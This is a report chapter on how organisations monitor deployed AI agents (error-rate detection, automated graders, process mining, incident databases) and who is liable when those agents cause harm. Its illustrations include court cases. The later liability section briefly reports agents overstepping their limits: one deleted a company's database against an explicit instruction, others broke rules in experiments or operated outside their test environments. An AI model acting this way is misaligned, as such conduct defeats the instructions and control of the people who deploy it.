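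| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Refusals that conflict with consumer law |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Whether customers who write poor English get fewer refunds |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the papers, and security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues think this could mean researchers have neglected human factors. Their method shows what specialists find difficult, but not how common each difficulty is.

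Several of the obstacles are commercial or organisational rather than technical. Participants said that customers may not pay extra for monitoring, and that some developers rush releases even where mistakes have serious consequences. One complained that an organisation can take months to approve a simple field study. Others had trouble hiring people who know what to measure.

### What the log can show

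Monitoring starts with a log of each request. The retailer should record the customer's message, the documents the agent retrieved, the versions of the model and the policy, every tool call, and any decision by a clerk. Participants in the NIST workshops found this hard when a system's parts ran in different places. If all four companies' systems had recorded the double refund under the same reference number, the retailer could have matched the records in minutes, provided its contracts gave it access to them.

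A detailed log creates a privacy problem, because customers mention illnesses, addresses and family disputes when they ask for refunds. Removing names may not be enough, since the time and details of an activity can still identify someone. Rao and colleagues also found that a company may be unable to share logs with others because of the law or its promises to customers. The retailer could delete messages after 30 days and keep only the decisions, amounts and version numbers, but it would then have less evidence for investigating a decline that took several months.

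Some warning signs, such as a change in the number of refusals, can be spotted without judging whether each decision was right. Suppose the agent normally refuses 100 of its 1,000 daily requests. If last year's policy ends up back in the shared folder, refusals might jump to 250, and the retailer would see this on the first day. But a surge in fraudulent claims could cause the same jump. And if a fault made the agent refuse 20 valid requests and pay 20 invalid ones, the number of refusals wouldn't change.

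To measure accuracy, the retailer needs to know the right decision in each case, which specialists call the ground truth. This information is often late, expensive or unavailable. For example, the retailer may not learn whether a kettle really leaks until it reaches the warehouse two weeks later. In practice, a clerk can grade a random sample of the agent's decisions on the evidence available.

### How long does it take to detect a doubling of errors?

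Suppose the supplier updates the model, and the agent's error rate rises from 2% to 4%. The retailer compares a random sample of decisions from before the update with one from after it. It first has to choose how much risk of a wrong conclusion to accept. At the usual 5% significance level, it has a 5% chance of seeing a change when there was none. With 80% power, it has an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. The number of graded cases it needs in each period is roughly

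*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new error rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 follow from the 5% level and the 80% power. For a rise from 2% to 4%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.058 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,140 cases. A clerk who grades 100 cases a day needs more than 11 days after the update to grade that many. During that time, the agent makes 20 extra errors a day, about 230 in total.

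The table repeats the calculation for other increases from 2%.

| New error rate | Graded cases needed in each period | Days at 100 a day | Extra errors in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 13,800 | 138 | 690 |
| 3% | 3,800 | 38 | 380 |
| 4% | 1,140 | 11 | 230 |
| 10% | 130 | 1.3 | 110 |

A small rise can therefore do more damage than a large one before the retailer detects it. The errors in the first row would go on for more than four months.

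If the retailer has graded enough past cases to know that the old error rate is 2%, it needs only about 500 new ones to detect the change. Grading them takes five days, during which about 100 extra errors occur. Detection is slower if the clerk misses errors. If the clerk spots only 70% of them, the measured rate rises from 1.4% to 2.8%, and the retailer needs about 1,640 cases in each period. About 330 extra errors occur before it has graded enough new cases.

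Testing many things at once makes a false alarm more likely. If the retailer tests 20 product groups separately at the 5% level, on average one will seem to have changed even when none has. Checking the running total every morning also raises the chance of a false alarm, unless the retailer uses a statistical method designed for repeated checks.

### Automated grading

A language model can grade every decision instead of a sample. Suppose a grading model flags 90% of the refund agent's wrong decisions but also 5% of its correct ones. When the agent is wrong 2% of the time, the grader flags 67 cases a day, 49 of them false alarms. If the error rate doubles, the grader flags 84 cases a day. By the same formula, the retailer could detect this rise in about four days, compared with 11 for the clerk.

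The result depends on the grader staying the same. If an update made it flag 7% of correct decisions instead of 5%, it would flag 87 cases a day even though the agent's error rate was still 2%. The agent's error rate would appear to have doubled, and the retailer might blame the wrong supplier. The retailer needs a clerk to regularly regrade some of the flagged and unflagged cases. The clerk should use a policy document obtained separately, because a grader given last year's policy will approve every refusal based on it.

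How much an automated check finds also depends on the model and the information it is given. In April 2026, after Anthropic found the bug that made its programming agent forgetful, it had two of its models review the faulty code. Given all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but its predecessor, Opus 4.6, did not.

### Complaints and alarms

Complaints are easy to collect, but they are one-sided. A customer may write again if the agent refuses a valid claim, but probably won't after receiving $160 for an $80 kettle. One participant in the NIST workshops said that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy.

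Complaints can also be too few to reveal a change. Suppose half of the agent's 20 daily errors are wrongful refusals, and one in ten of the affected customers complains. The retailer gets one complaint a day. If the error rate doubles, it gets two, and staff could easily put the increase down to chance. Complaints are more useful for finding errors that nobody thought to measure. For example, a customer who reported a dangerous kettle and heard nothing may be the first to reveal that nobody is responsible for the product-safety queue.

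An alarm helps only if someone knows what to do about it. Participants wanted organisations to set thresholds that trigger a review or a correction, but they said it was often unclear what should happen after an anomaly. The retailer could write down rules such as these:

- If the software finds two payments for one item, it holds further payments on that order and alerts the supplier.
- If the agent refuses more than 15% of requests in a day, a clerk reads 50 of the refusals that afternoon.
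- If the graded error rate reaches 4%, the refund manager lowers the payment limit until someone finds the cause.

With 1,000 requests a day, chance alone would almost never raise refusals from 10% to 15%, so the second rule should produce few false alarms. But managers should be careful about making such a measure a target. If they reward the team for a low refusal rate, the team may loosen the policy, and the rate will no longer be a good measure of the agent's behaviour.

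### When the supplier changes something

The model the retailer rents can get worse even when the retailer changes nothing. In IBM's *Limited Control and Rising Dependencies Leave Enterprises Exposed*, executives reported unexpected changes in the AI services they used, including withdrawn models and worse performance. Even the supplier may be slow to notice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how faults in the company's servers and their software made its Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025.

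The first fault began on 5 August and sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests among its servers made this more common, and two days later the share reached 16% in the worst hour. Once one of a user's messages had gone to the wrong server, later ones tended to go there too, so some people got many poor answers while others noticed nothing.

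On 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers caused a second fault. The models occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or made obvious errors in code. The third fault also began in late August. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing from a list of likely next words or word fragments, and a software bug sometimes dropped the most likely one. A workaround had hidden this bug, but engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

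Anthropic's benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups didn't catch the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still pass a test. The results also varied too much by chance to reveal a small decline. Suppose a request that reached the wrong server was 10 percentage points more likely to fail. If 0.8% of requests went astray, the overall failure rate would rise by 0.08 points. If 16% did, it would rise by 1.6 points. Comparing the two groups of servers would show the full 10-point gap.

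Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers couldn't examine many of the bad answers. The complaints were also confusing, because the three faults had different symptoms and affected different services. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's change to the servers. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025), an incident notice for customers, that it had found the causes.

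Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a test for unexpected characters before each release. These changes address the faults it found, but a deployer can't check how well they work.

The retailer can run its own check each night by putting the same 200 past requests through the agent, with payments switched off, and comparing the answers with the correct ones. Models can answer the same request differently each time, so the retailer should first run the set several times to learn how much the results normally vary. If the agent does worse on live requests but not on the fixed set, the live requests have probably changed. If it does worse on both, the cause is more likely the model, the instructions or the documents.

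A fixed set can miss a rare fault, however. With 0.8% of requests going to the wrong servers, a run of 200 would include fewer than two of them on average, and the retailer would probably see nothing unusual. The share also depended on where a company rented the model. On Amazon's cloud service, it never exceeded 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%.

The faults in Anthropic's programming agent in spring 2026 were hard to find from inside the company. Many employees used a different version from the public one, and two unrelated experiments made the memory bug difficult to reproduce. InfoQ (2026) reports independent evidence from a user, Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 of her own session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code straight away. Anthropic hasn't confirmed everything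 in her analysis, but the symptoms closely match the faults the company described.

The files Laurenzo used recorded how the agent worked as well as what it produced, an advantage many deployers lack. The retailer should also keep a dated list of every change to the instructions, documents, tools and model, and compare it with the error rate. The contract could require the supplier to give notice of changes, but the supplier can't report faults it doesn't know about.

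### Reconstructing what an agent did

Process mining is an established way to find out how work actually gets done. Process-mining software takes a log of entries, each with a case number, an activity and a time, and reconstructs the route each case took. An organisation can then compare these routes with its official procedure. *Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to AI agents. The researchers, most of whom work at the software company SAP, designed a log format that existing process-mining tools can read.

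The log records each user message, model call, tool use and handover between agents. It also records how long the steps took, what they cost and, where available, the model's written reasoning. Ordinary logs for AI agents contain much of this information but mainly help programmers examine single runs. Vu and colleagues wanted managers to be able to compare hundreds of runs.

The researchers tested the format on a simulated coffee shop in which four agents handled orders, stock, preparation and customer service. They induced some failures, such as invented information and repeated loops. Eighteen practitioners, including consultants, process managers and a security expert, used the shop for an hour and produced 371 cases.

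The logs showed several departures from the procedure. The order agent left out the step that calculates the total price, and the barista agent skipped its estimate of the preparation time and later remade an item. In one group of similar orders, the barista agent made the estimate in 13 cases and skipped it in four. The 371 cases cost $9.82 in total model fees, or less than three cents each.

Of the practitioners, 83% said the method made the agents' behaviour at least moderately more transparent, and 78% said the differences between routes were the most valuable information. But Vu and colleagues measured only opinions. They didn't test whether people with the dashboards found more faults or made better decisions, and they used no data from a working business. *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of observation as an emerging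 research direction.

The method could find every payment the refund agent made without first checking for earlier refunds. Nobody would have to grade the decisions, so the retailer could examine all 1,000 cases a day. If the agent often skipped the check, the retailer could add a rule to the payment software that blocks such payments.

Process mining would miss the outdated policy, however, because the agent would look up the order, open the policy, apply the limit and refuse the refund, as the procedure requires. The method also treats each conversation as one case, so the route would be misleading if a customer asked about a kettle and then a toaster. When a model provides no written reasoning, the log shows that the agent skipped a step but not why.

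### AI use that leaves no log

These methods apply only to systems the organisation knows about. Suppose a refund clerk with too many cases pastes customers' messages into a chatbot on a personal account and copies its replies. The retailer can see from its records that the clerk works quickly, but not that customers' details went to another company or that a chatbot wrote the mistaken advice in one of the replies. Participants in the NIST workshops said employees may do this even when they have an approved tool.

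People in the industry call such unapproved use "shadow AI". Among organisations that had suffered data breaches, 63% had no policies for managing AI or preventing its unapproved use, according to PYMNTS's *IBM Finds Improper Controls in 97% of AI-Related Data Breaches*. IBM also found that breaches cost $670,000 more on average at organisations with a high level of unapproved use. The AI use may not have caused the extra cost, because companies that overlook it may have weak security in other ways too.

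Whole departments can also adopt AI without telling the technology staff. In IBM's (2026) survey of 2,000 senior technology executives, 70% said teams across the business were deploying technology faster than the executives' own departments could track.

The retailer can look for AI services in its network records and expense claims, but neither will show when a clerk uses AI on a private phone. A ban may push more use onto private phones. The retailer would probably learn more from an anonymous staff survey about which tools people use and what the approved ones lack. If clerks want help drafting replies, the retailer could provide a tool for that and log how they use it.

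### Why incident counts don't give a rate

An organisation might also want to know how often systems like its own fail elsewhere. Public databases collect incidents, events in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. Volunteers submit news reports to the AI Incident Database, which combines reports of the same event into one entry. TIME reports that incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that by October 2025 the year's total had passed that of 2024. Part of the rise reflects greater media attention.

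The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated monitor. It counts incidents as well as hazards, and it defines hazards as events that could plausibly have led to harm. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The OECD says in one place that about 10 a day qualify and in another that about 30 do. It acknowledges that the monitor probably captures only some of what happens.

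Like users' public posts about agents that overstepped their limits, these databases don't show how often systems were used without incident. Suppose they listed 10 serious failures of refund agents one year and 20 the next. If the number of such agents had tripled, each would have been less likely to be listed in the second year. If journalists had also become more interested in such failures, even that comparison would be unreliable.

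Small errors, such as refunding a kettle twice, wouldn't make the news, and some serious harm is spread too thinly to attract attention. If an agent underpaid 20,000 customers by $2 each, the retailer would wrongly keep $40,000, and hardly anyone would complain.

Changes in the share of coverage are just as hard to interpret. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) divides the monitor's reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share over time. If a theme grew from 100 reports out of 1,000 to 150 out of 3,000, its share would fall from 10% to 5%. For a deployer, the databases are more useful as a source of test cases. The retailer could read about failures of other customer-service agents and check whether its own would fail in the same way.

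Surveys can uncover incidents that never make the news, but they depend on what executives know and choose to report. In IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026), 80% of executives said an AI-related incident had reached their board or top managers in the past year. According to Market Business News, the survey covered 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

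IBM sells AI technology and consulting, so it benefits if companies worry about governance. The 80% figure covers everything from a wrong decision to a security breach, and a company that monitors its systems well may send more incidents to the board than one that overlooks them, so the figure is not a failure rate. Only 40% of organisations with such an incident changed their governance policy or framework, but others may have fixed the software or retrained staff.

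In the same survey, only 21% of executives said their organisation continuously monitored the risks of AI supplied by other companies, and 54% saw gaps in how their governance covered suppliers' systems. When the business wanted to deploy AI faster than governance allowed, 56% said they continued within agreed risk limits, while 33% said they waited. The executives were describing their own organisations, and IBM didn't inspect the systems.

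IBM's June survey of technology executives gives an average of 54 agent incidents per organisation a year. It defines an incident as any unintended or harmful event that a person had to correct. By that definition, a retailer whose clerk corrected one refund made by an AI agent each day would have 365 incidents a year from that agent. The average therefore depends heavily on which corrections organisations notice and record.

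The retailer can calculate a failure rate for its own agent because it knows how many requests the agent handles. It should record smaller failures and near misses, such as a duplicate payment that the software stopped in time, as well as any incidents the law requires it to report. Three stopped duplicates in 30,000 requests would be a rate of one in 10,000. If there were 12 in a similar number of requests the next month, the retailer would have reason to call its supplier, even though no customer had yet received the wrong amount.

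## Who answers when a deployed AI system causes harm?

Good records can show which part of a system failed, but they don't settle who should pay for the damage. Suppose a customer writes that a kettle gives electric shocks. The refund agent drafts a reply saying the kettle will be safe once it has dried out. A clerk with 84 seconds for each case approves the reply, and the customer uses the kettle again and is seriously injured.

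People who ask who is responsible may want to know who caused the injury, who could have prevented it, who owes the customer an explanation, or who is legally liable, meaning required by law to pay. Each question can have a different answer.

| Party | Part in the injury | What could have prevented it | What the party can explain | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Its model invented the advice | Training that makes such errors rarer | How it tested the model | Possibly liable in the EU for a defective component |
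| Software supplier | Its software let the agent give safety advice | A block on such replies | The agent's design and logs | Possibly liable in the EU for a defective product |
| Retailer | It used the agent and overloaded the clerk | Sending every report of a shock to a trained person | Why it chose the agent and how it supervised it | The customer's most likely target |
| Clerk | Approved the reply | Rejecting it | What was on the screen | Rarely pays, because employers usually answer for mistakes at work |

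The model produced the false sentence, but the AI company couldn't have known about this kettle. The retailer could have prevented the injury most easily, yet it can't explain why the model made the error. The clerk was the last to handle the reply and had the least power to change how the system worked.

### The airline that blamed its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights. According to the chatbot, customers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt booked two flights and applied within a week, but the airline refused the claim.

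British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it had carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt had lost money by reasonably relying on it. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

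The tribunal held Air Canada liable without needing to find out why the chatbot was wrong. Air Canada gave it no information about how the chatbot worked, and no supplier took part in the case. An organisation can therefore be liable for an error nobody has explained. If the retailer's agent promised shoppers 120 days to return a faulty kettle, the retailer could hardly defend itself by pointing to the correct policy on another page.

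The decision has limited weight elsewhere, since a small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada also relied on contract terms that it never showed the tribunal, so the case leaves open whether a clear term could protect a company.

### Can the supplier of a hiring tool be liable?

Moffatt sued the company that used the chatbot. In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, which supplies job-screening software, but none of the employers that used it. Mobley had applied for more than 100 jobs at those companies, and every one rejected him, often within minutes.

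US job discrimination law applies to employers and to "any agent" of an employer, meaning a person or company that acts on the employer's behalf, not an AI agent. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* but let the claims of disparate impact continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. A practice has a disparate impact if it disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Lin reasoned that, as Mobley described it, Workday's software took part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

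Legal agents normally work under the control of the people they act for, but an employer can't inspect Workday's scoring rules. Chang (2026) argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that the employer still has enough control for Workday to count as its agent, because it can switch features off, audit the results, overrule them or end the contract. These powers alone would make almost any software supplier an agent, so Chang adds a test of how much the software contributes to the decision. The test would cover a company that scores applicants but not one that only stores their applications.

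Political changes have weakened public enforcement more than they have weakened Mobley's claim. In January 2025 the federal employment agency withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring, and in April an executive order made disparate-impact cases a low priority for federal agencies. Workday has also argued that part of the case depends on courts deferring to the agency's views, a practice the Supreme Court ended in 2024. Chang replies that the theory survives because the meaning of "agent" comes from the statute and long-standing common law.

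The dispute is now about whether applicants can sue together. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed an opt-in collective action over age discrimination. An order of 7 October 2026 confirmed that more than 15,000 people had joined, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify wider classes alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. They argue that Workday used the same screening design for all its customers, so a court can decide in a single case whether that design discriminates, as Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains.

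Workday opposed the classes on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes both filings. Workday says it is a software vendor that made none of the decisions, and that each customer chooses which features to switch on. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people, and that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that didn't.

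That comparison is weaker than it sounds. A rejected applicant has the same experience with or without the software, so the court would need to know whether older applicants did worse where employers used it. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data the company handed over contain no ages. If so, the applicants may struggle to prove harm even if the software caused it.

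Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone or whether Workday was in fact the employers' agent. If the group cases fail, individuals could still sue, but few people would pay for a lawyer and a statistician over one rejected application.

A ruling against Workday wouldn't release the employers from liability. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that since October a Connecticut law has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. The supplier and the deployer could then both be liable for the same rejection.

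### An American regulator on "rogue" agents

In a newer version of Air Canada's argument, a company says its AI agent escaped control. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), rejected such claims at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable* quotes him promising to keep resisting "this anthropomorphising" while he runs the agency. He argued that nobody would blame a tool for doing what a person told it to do. He added that when companies had described systems as beyond human control, audit trails later showed that the systems had followed instructions.

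Ferguson's factual claim doesn't hold for every incident. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database broke an explicit instruction, and agents in experiments often break rules they have just written down. But his conclusion about responsibility doesn't depend on that claim. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that an agent's power to do harm comes from people, who choose its tools, issue its access tokens and decide when it must ask for approval.

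It is less clear which people Ferguson meant. Reuters took him to mean the developers who instruct agents. For the refund agent, the AI company trained the model, the supplier wrote most of the instructions, and the retailer wrote the refund policy. Brinsa concludes that the word "developer" is too vague to establish who is liable.

Ferguson's record suggests he takes a narrow view of when a supplier is at fault for misuse of its tool. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, a writing service that customers could use to produce fake reviews. He argued that the supplier of a tool with lawful uses should be responsible for misuse only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will break the law. The FTC set aside the Rytr order in December 2025, under his leadership. He would therefore probably distinguish between a supplier whose customer misuses a tool and a company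 whose own agent does damage while doing its work.

The remarks are not law, but the FTC has begun to act. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan reports a formal FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR that covers agents operating outside their test environments. Other areas of law fit agents less well. The article also describes US Senate testimony by law professor Paul Ohm, who pointed out that the main federal hacking law applies only when a person intentionally accesses a computer. If an agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter, prosecutors may find no person with that intent.

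### What changes when software is a product

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, has made it easier for people to claim against software makers. It replaces rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Many summaries give the start date as a day later, because the original text read "after 9 December" until the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to "after 8 December".

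Under the directive, software counts as a product, including standalone AI systems. Product Law Perspective (2026) notes that their developers now face strict liability, as makers of physical goods do. The injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The customer with the kettle wouldn't have to prove how the supplier should have tested its agent. A court would still have to decide whether a false statement about safety made the software defective.

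Proving a defect is hard for someone who can't see inside the software. The directive therefore lets courts order a company to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect when one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A software company remains responsible for its updates after the sale, and a missing security update can itself be a defect. The law firm Reed Smith adds that companies can't use a contract to exclude this liability to the injured person.

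If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the customer can claim against the importer or others in the supply chain. A retailer that only uses a supplier's agent isn't normally liable under these rules, but one that builds its own agent counts as the manufacturer. A claimant has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products* explains that the right to compensation expires 10 years after the product reaches the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

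The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so it wouldn't have helped Moffatt or Mobley, and it wouldn't help a customer if the refund agent wrongly denied them $80. They would have to claim under contract, consumer or discrimination law. The retailer couldn't use the directive to recover duplicate refunds either, because it protects people, not businesses.

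### Robodebt

Simple automation can also do great harm while everyone involved blames someone else. Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used a scheme now known as Robodebt to claim money back from people who had received welfare payments. The scheme's central calculation was a division that anyone could do by hand, and no AI model was involved.

Welfare recipients had to report their income every fortnight, and their payments depended on that fortnight's income. The tax office held only yearly totals. The government's computers compared the two records and, where they differed, sent the person a request to explain. If the person didn't reply or couldn't find old payslips, the system divided the yearly income by 26 and used the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

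Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, from July to December. The student then loses the job and correctly claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the next 13. For simplicity, assume the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $200 a fortnight.

The yearly income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight. At that income the benefit would fall by $400 (half of $800), to $100. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of $400 in each of 13 fortnights and issues a demand for $5,200, although the student owes nothing.

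Averaging gives the right answer only when someone earns about the same every fortnight. Many people claim welfare because their work is irregular, so the method was least reliable for the people it targeted. Staff had used averages before, but they had often checked with employers, and the automated scheme shifted that work to recipients.

Officials had warnings from the beginning. In late 2014, government lawyers advised that using averages in this way didn't comply with social security law. In 2017, a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, told senior managers that the debts were wrong. The same year, a member of the national appeals tribunal, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, and because these rulings weren't public, other recipients didn't learn of them. A law firm's draft advice in 2018 also found the practice unlawful,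 but the department never had it finalised. The government stopped relying on averages only in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

By then it had claimed about $1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that ministers and senior officials had shown little interest in whether the scheme was lawful, and that some officials had tried to hide its legal weakness. It also found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet, had allowed Cabinet to be misled, which he denies.

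The government repaid the money it had collected and agreed to pay $112 million in compensation, followed by a further $475 million in a settlement announced in 2025. In practice, taxpayers covered these costs, while most of the people who could have stopped the scheme paid nothing. The consequences for individuals were much milder. A later inquiry by the public service found that 12 current and former officials had broken its code of conduct 97 times, but no one lost their job as a result.

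The case also shows why explanations matter, apart from compensation. A recipient who could see that the department had divided a yearly total by 26 might have spotted the error at once. The Commission recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on the nearest human operator, who had little control over the system. The title compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator bears the moral and legal consequences, while the system keeps its good reputation.

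One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots lost control. They made serious mistakes, but they had spent most of their flying hours watching automation fly the plane, and had to take over just after the speed sensors had failed. Elish argues that accounts that focused on pilot error neglected how the system had shaped those mistakes.

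The clerk in the kettle case fits this description closely. The retailer can truthfully say that a person approved the reply, but it set a workload that left 84 seconds for each case, and the clerk couldn't change that workload. The law will usually make the employer pay, but the clerk may still lose their job.

Robodebt fits this pattern only in part. The burden first fell on welfare recipients, who did not operate the system and had even less control than the staff. Frontline workers had to defend debts that some of them knew were wrong. But the Royal Commission, which could compel officials to testify and hand over documents, later placed most of the blame on people at the top. Blame can therefore move back up an organisation if someone has the power to obtain the records.

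In Moffatt's case, the airline tried to blame the machine and expected the customer to have checked another page. Ferguson's complaint about "rogue" agents concerns a similar attempt to shift blame. Elish, by contrast, describes a person who takes the blame for a system.

Workday's defence is harder to judge. Employers do have the authority to decide whom to reject, so Workday isn't necessarily evading responsibility by pointing to them. Suppose software ranks 1,000 applications and a recruiter reads only the top 50. The recruiter decides on those 50, but the ranking has in effect rejected the other 950. Workday's argument is much stronger if recruiters routinely read applications from every part of the list. The court will need evidence of how recruiters actually used the rankings.

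Elish's idea describes a risk, but it isn't enough to determine how much blame an operator deserves. A clerk who had ten minutes, a clear warning on the screen and the authority to stop the reply would share the blame.

### Who should pay?

The simplest proposal is to make the deployer liable. Customers know which company they dealt with but may never learn who made its AI model. A deployer that must pay for errors also has a reason to choose its system carefully and test it. British regulators take a similar approach. *Agentic AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say* (Poultney, 2026) reports that four of them consider organisations responsible for the agents they deploy. The same regulators accept that blame is harder to trace when several agents are involved, according to *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

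Deployer liability works badly when the deployer can't fix the fault. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply. Suppose 500 retailers use the same refund software, and duplicate payments cost each of them $2,000 a year, or $1 million in total. The supplier could add a check for $20,000, while each retailer could build its own for $1,500, or $750,000 altogether. Each retailer has a reason to spend the $1,500 if retailers bear the losses, but if the supplier bears them, it will spend $20,000 and solve the problem for everyone.

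By contrast, the retailer should answer for the outdated refund policy, because it can delete the file in a minute, while the supplier may not know the file exists. A rule that always held the supplier responsible would therefore be as wasteful as one that always held the retailer responsible.

Working out which party was best placed to prevent a harm takes an investigation, and nobody will investigate a dispute over $80. It seems more practical for the deployer to compensate the customer promptly and then recover the money from the supplier if the supplier was at fault. This protects the customer and gives the supplier a reason to fix its software. It works only if the deployer can get the supplier's logs and its contract with the supplier lets it recover a meaningful amount.

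### What contracts and insurance leave out

Contracts often leave most of the loss with the deployer. A common clause limits the supplier's liability to the fees the deployer paid in the previous 12 months. If a retailer pays $24,000 a year and a software fault sends out $180,000 in false refunds, the retailer can recover at most $24,000 from the supplier. It has to absorb the remaining $156,000 unless it can get the money back from the customers who received it.

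Businesses rarely publish the contracts they negotiate, so there is little systematic evidence about them. In 2025, the contract-analysis firm TermScout reported that 88% of AI suppliers limited their own liability and only 17% promised that their product complied with the relevant regulations. Lawyers still cite these figures, which mostly reflect suppliers' standard terms. A large bank can often negotiate better terms, but a small retailer usually can't.

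Insurance may not fill the gap. In January 2026, new standard clauses for general liability policies became available from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for many US insurers. These policies typically pay when a business injures someone or damages their property. Insurers can now choose to add a broad clause that excludes claims arising from generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, or a narrower one that excludes only some of these claims, such as defamation. If the retailer's policy contains the broad clause, the retailer may have no cover for the customer's injury. The policy probably wouldn't cover the false refunds anyway, because the retailer lost its own money.

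The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims involving any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. The requests reflect insurers' concern about AI-related claims, but they don't establish how many businesses have lost cover.

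Insurers worry most about many customers making claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 retailers, and each has a 1% chance a year of a $50,000 loss. The expected cost is $500,000 a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer will almost never face more than about 20 claims, or $1 million, in a year. If the retailers all use the same model and one fault affects them all, the insurer may pay nothing for decades and then $50 million in a single year. The expected cost is the same, but a small insurer might not survive the $50 million payout.

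Other insurers see a market in covering AI errors. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that covers losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. It might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, but it wouldn't if the accuracy had been 85% from the start. To claim under a policy like this, the retailer would need to have measured its agent's accuracy before anything went wrong.

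## What must an organisation do before, during and after deployment?

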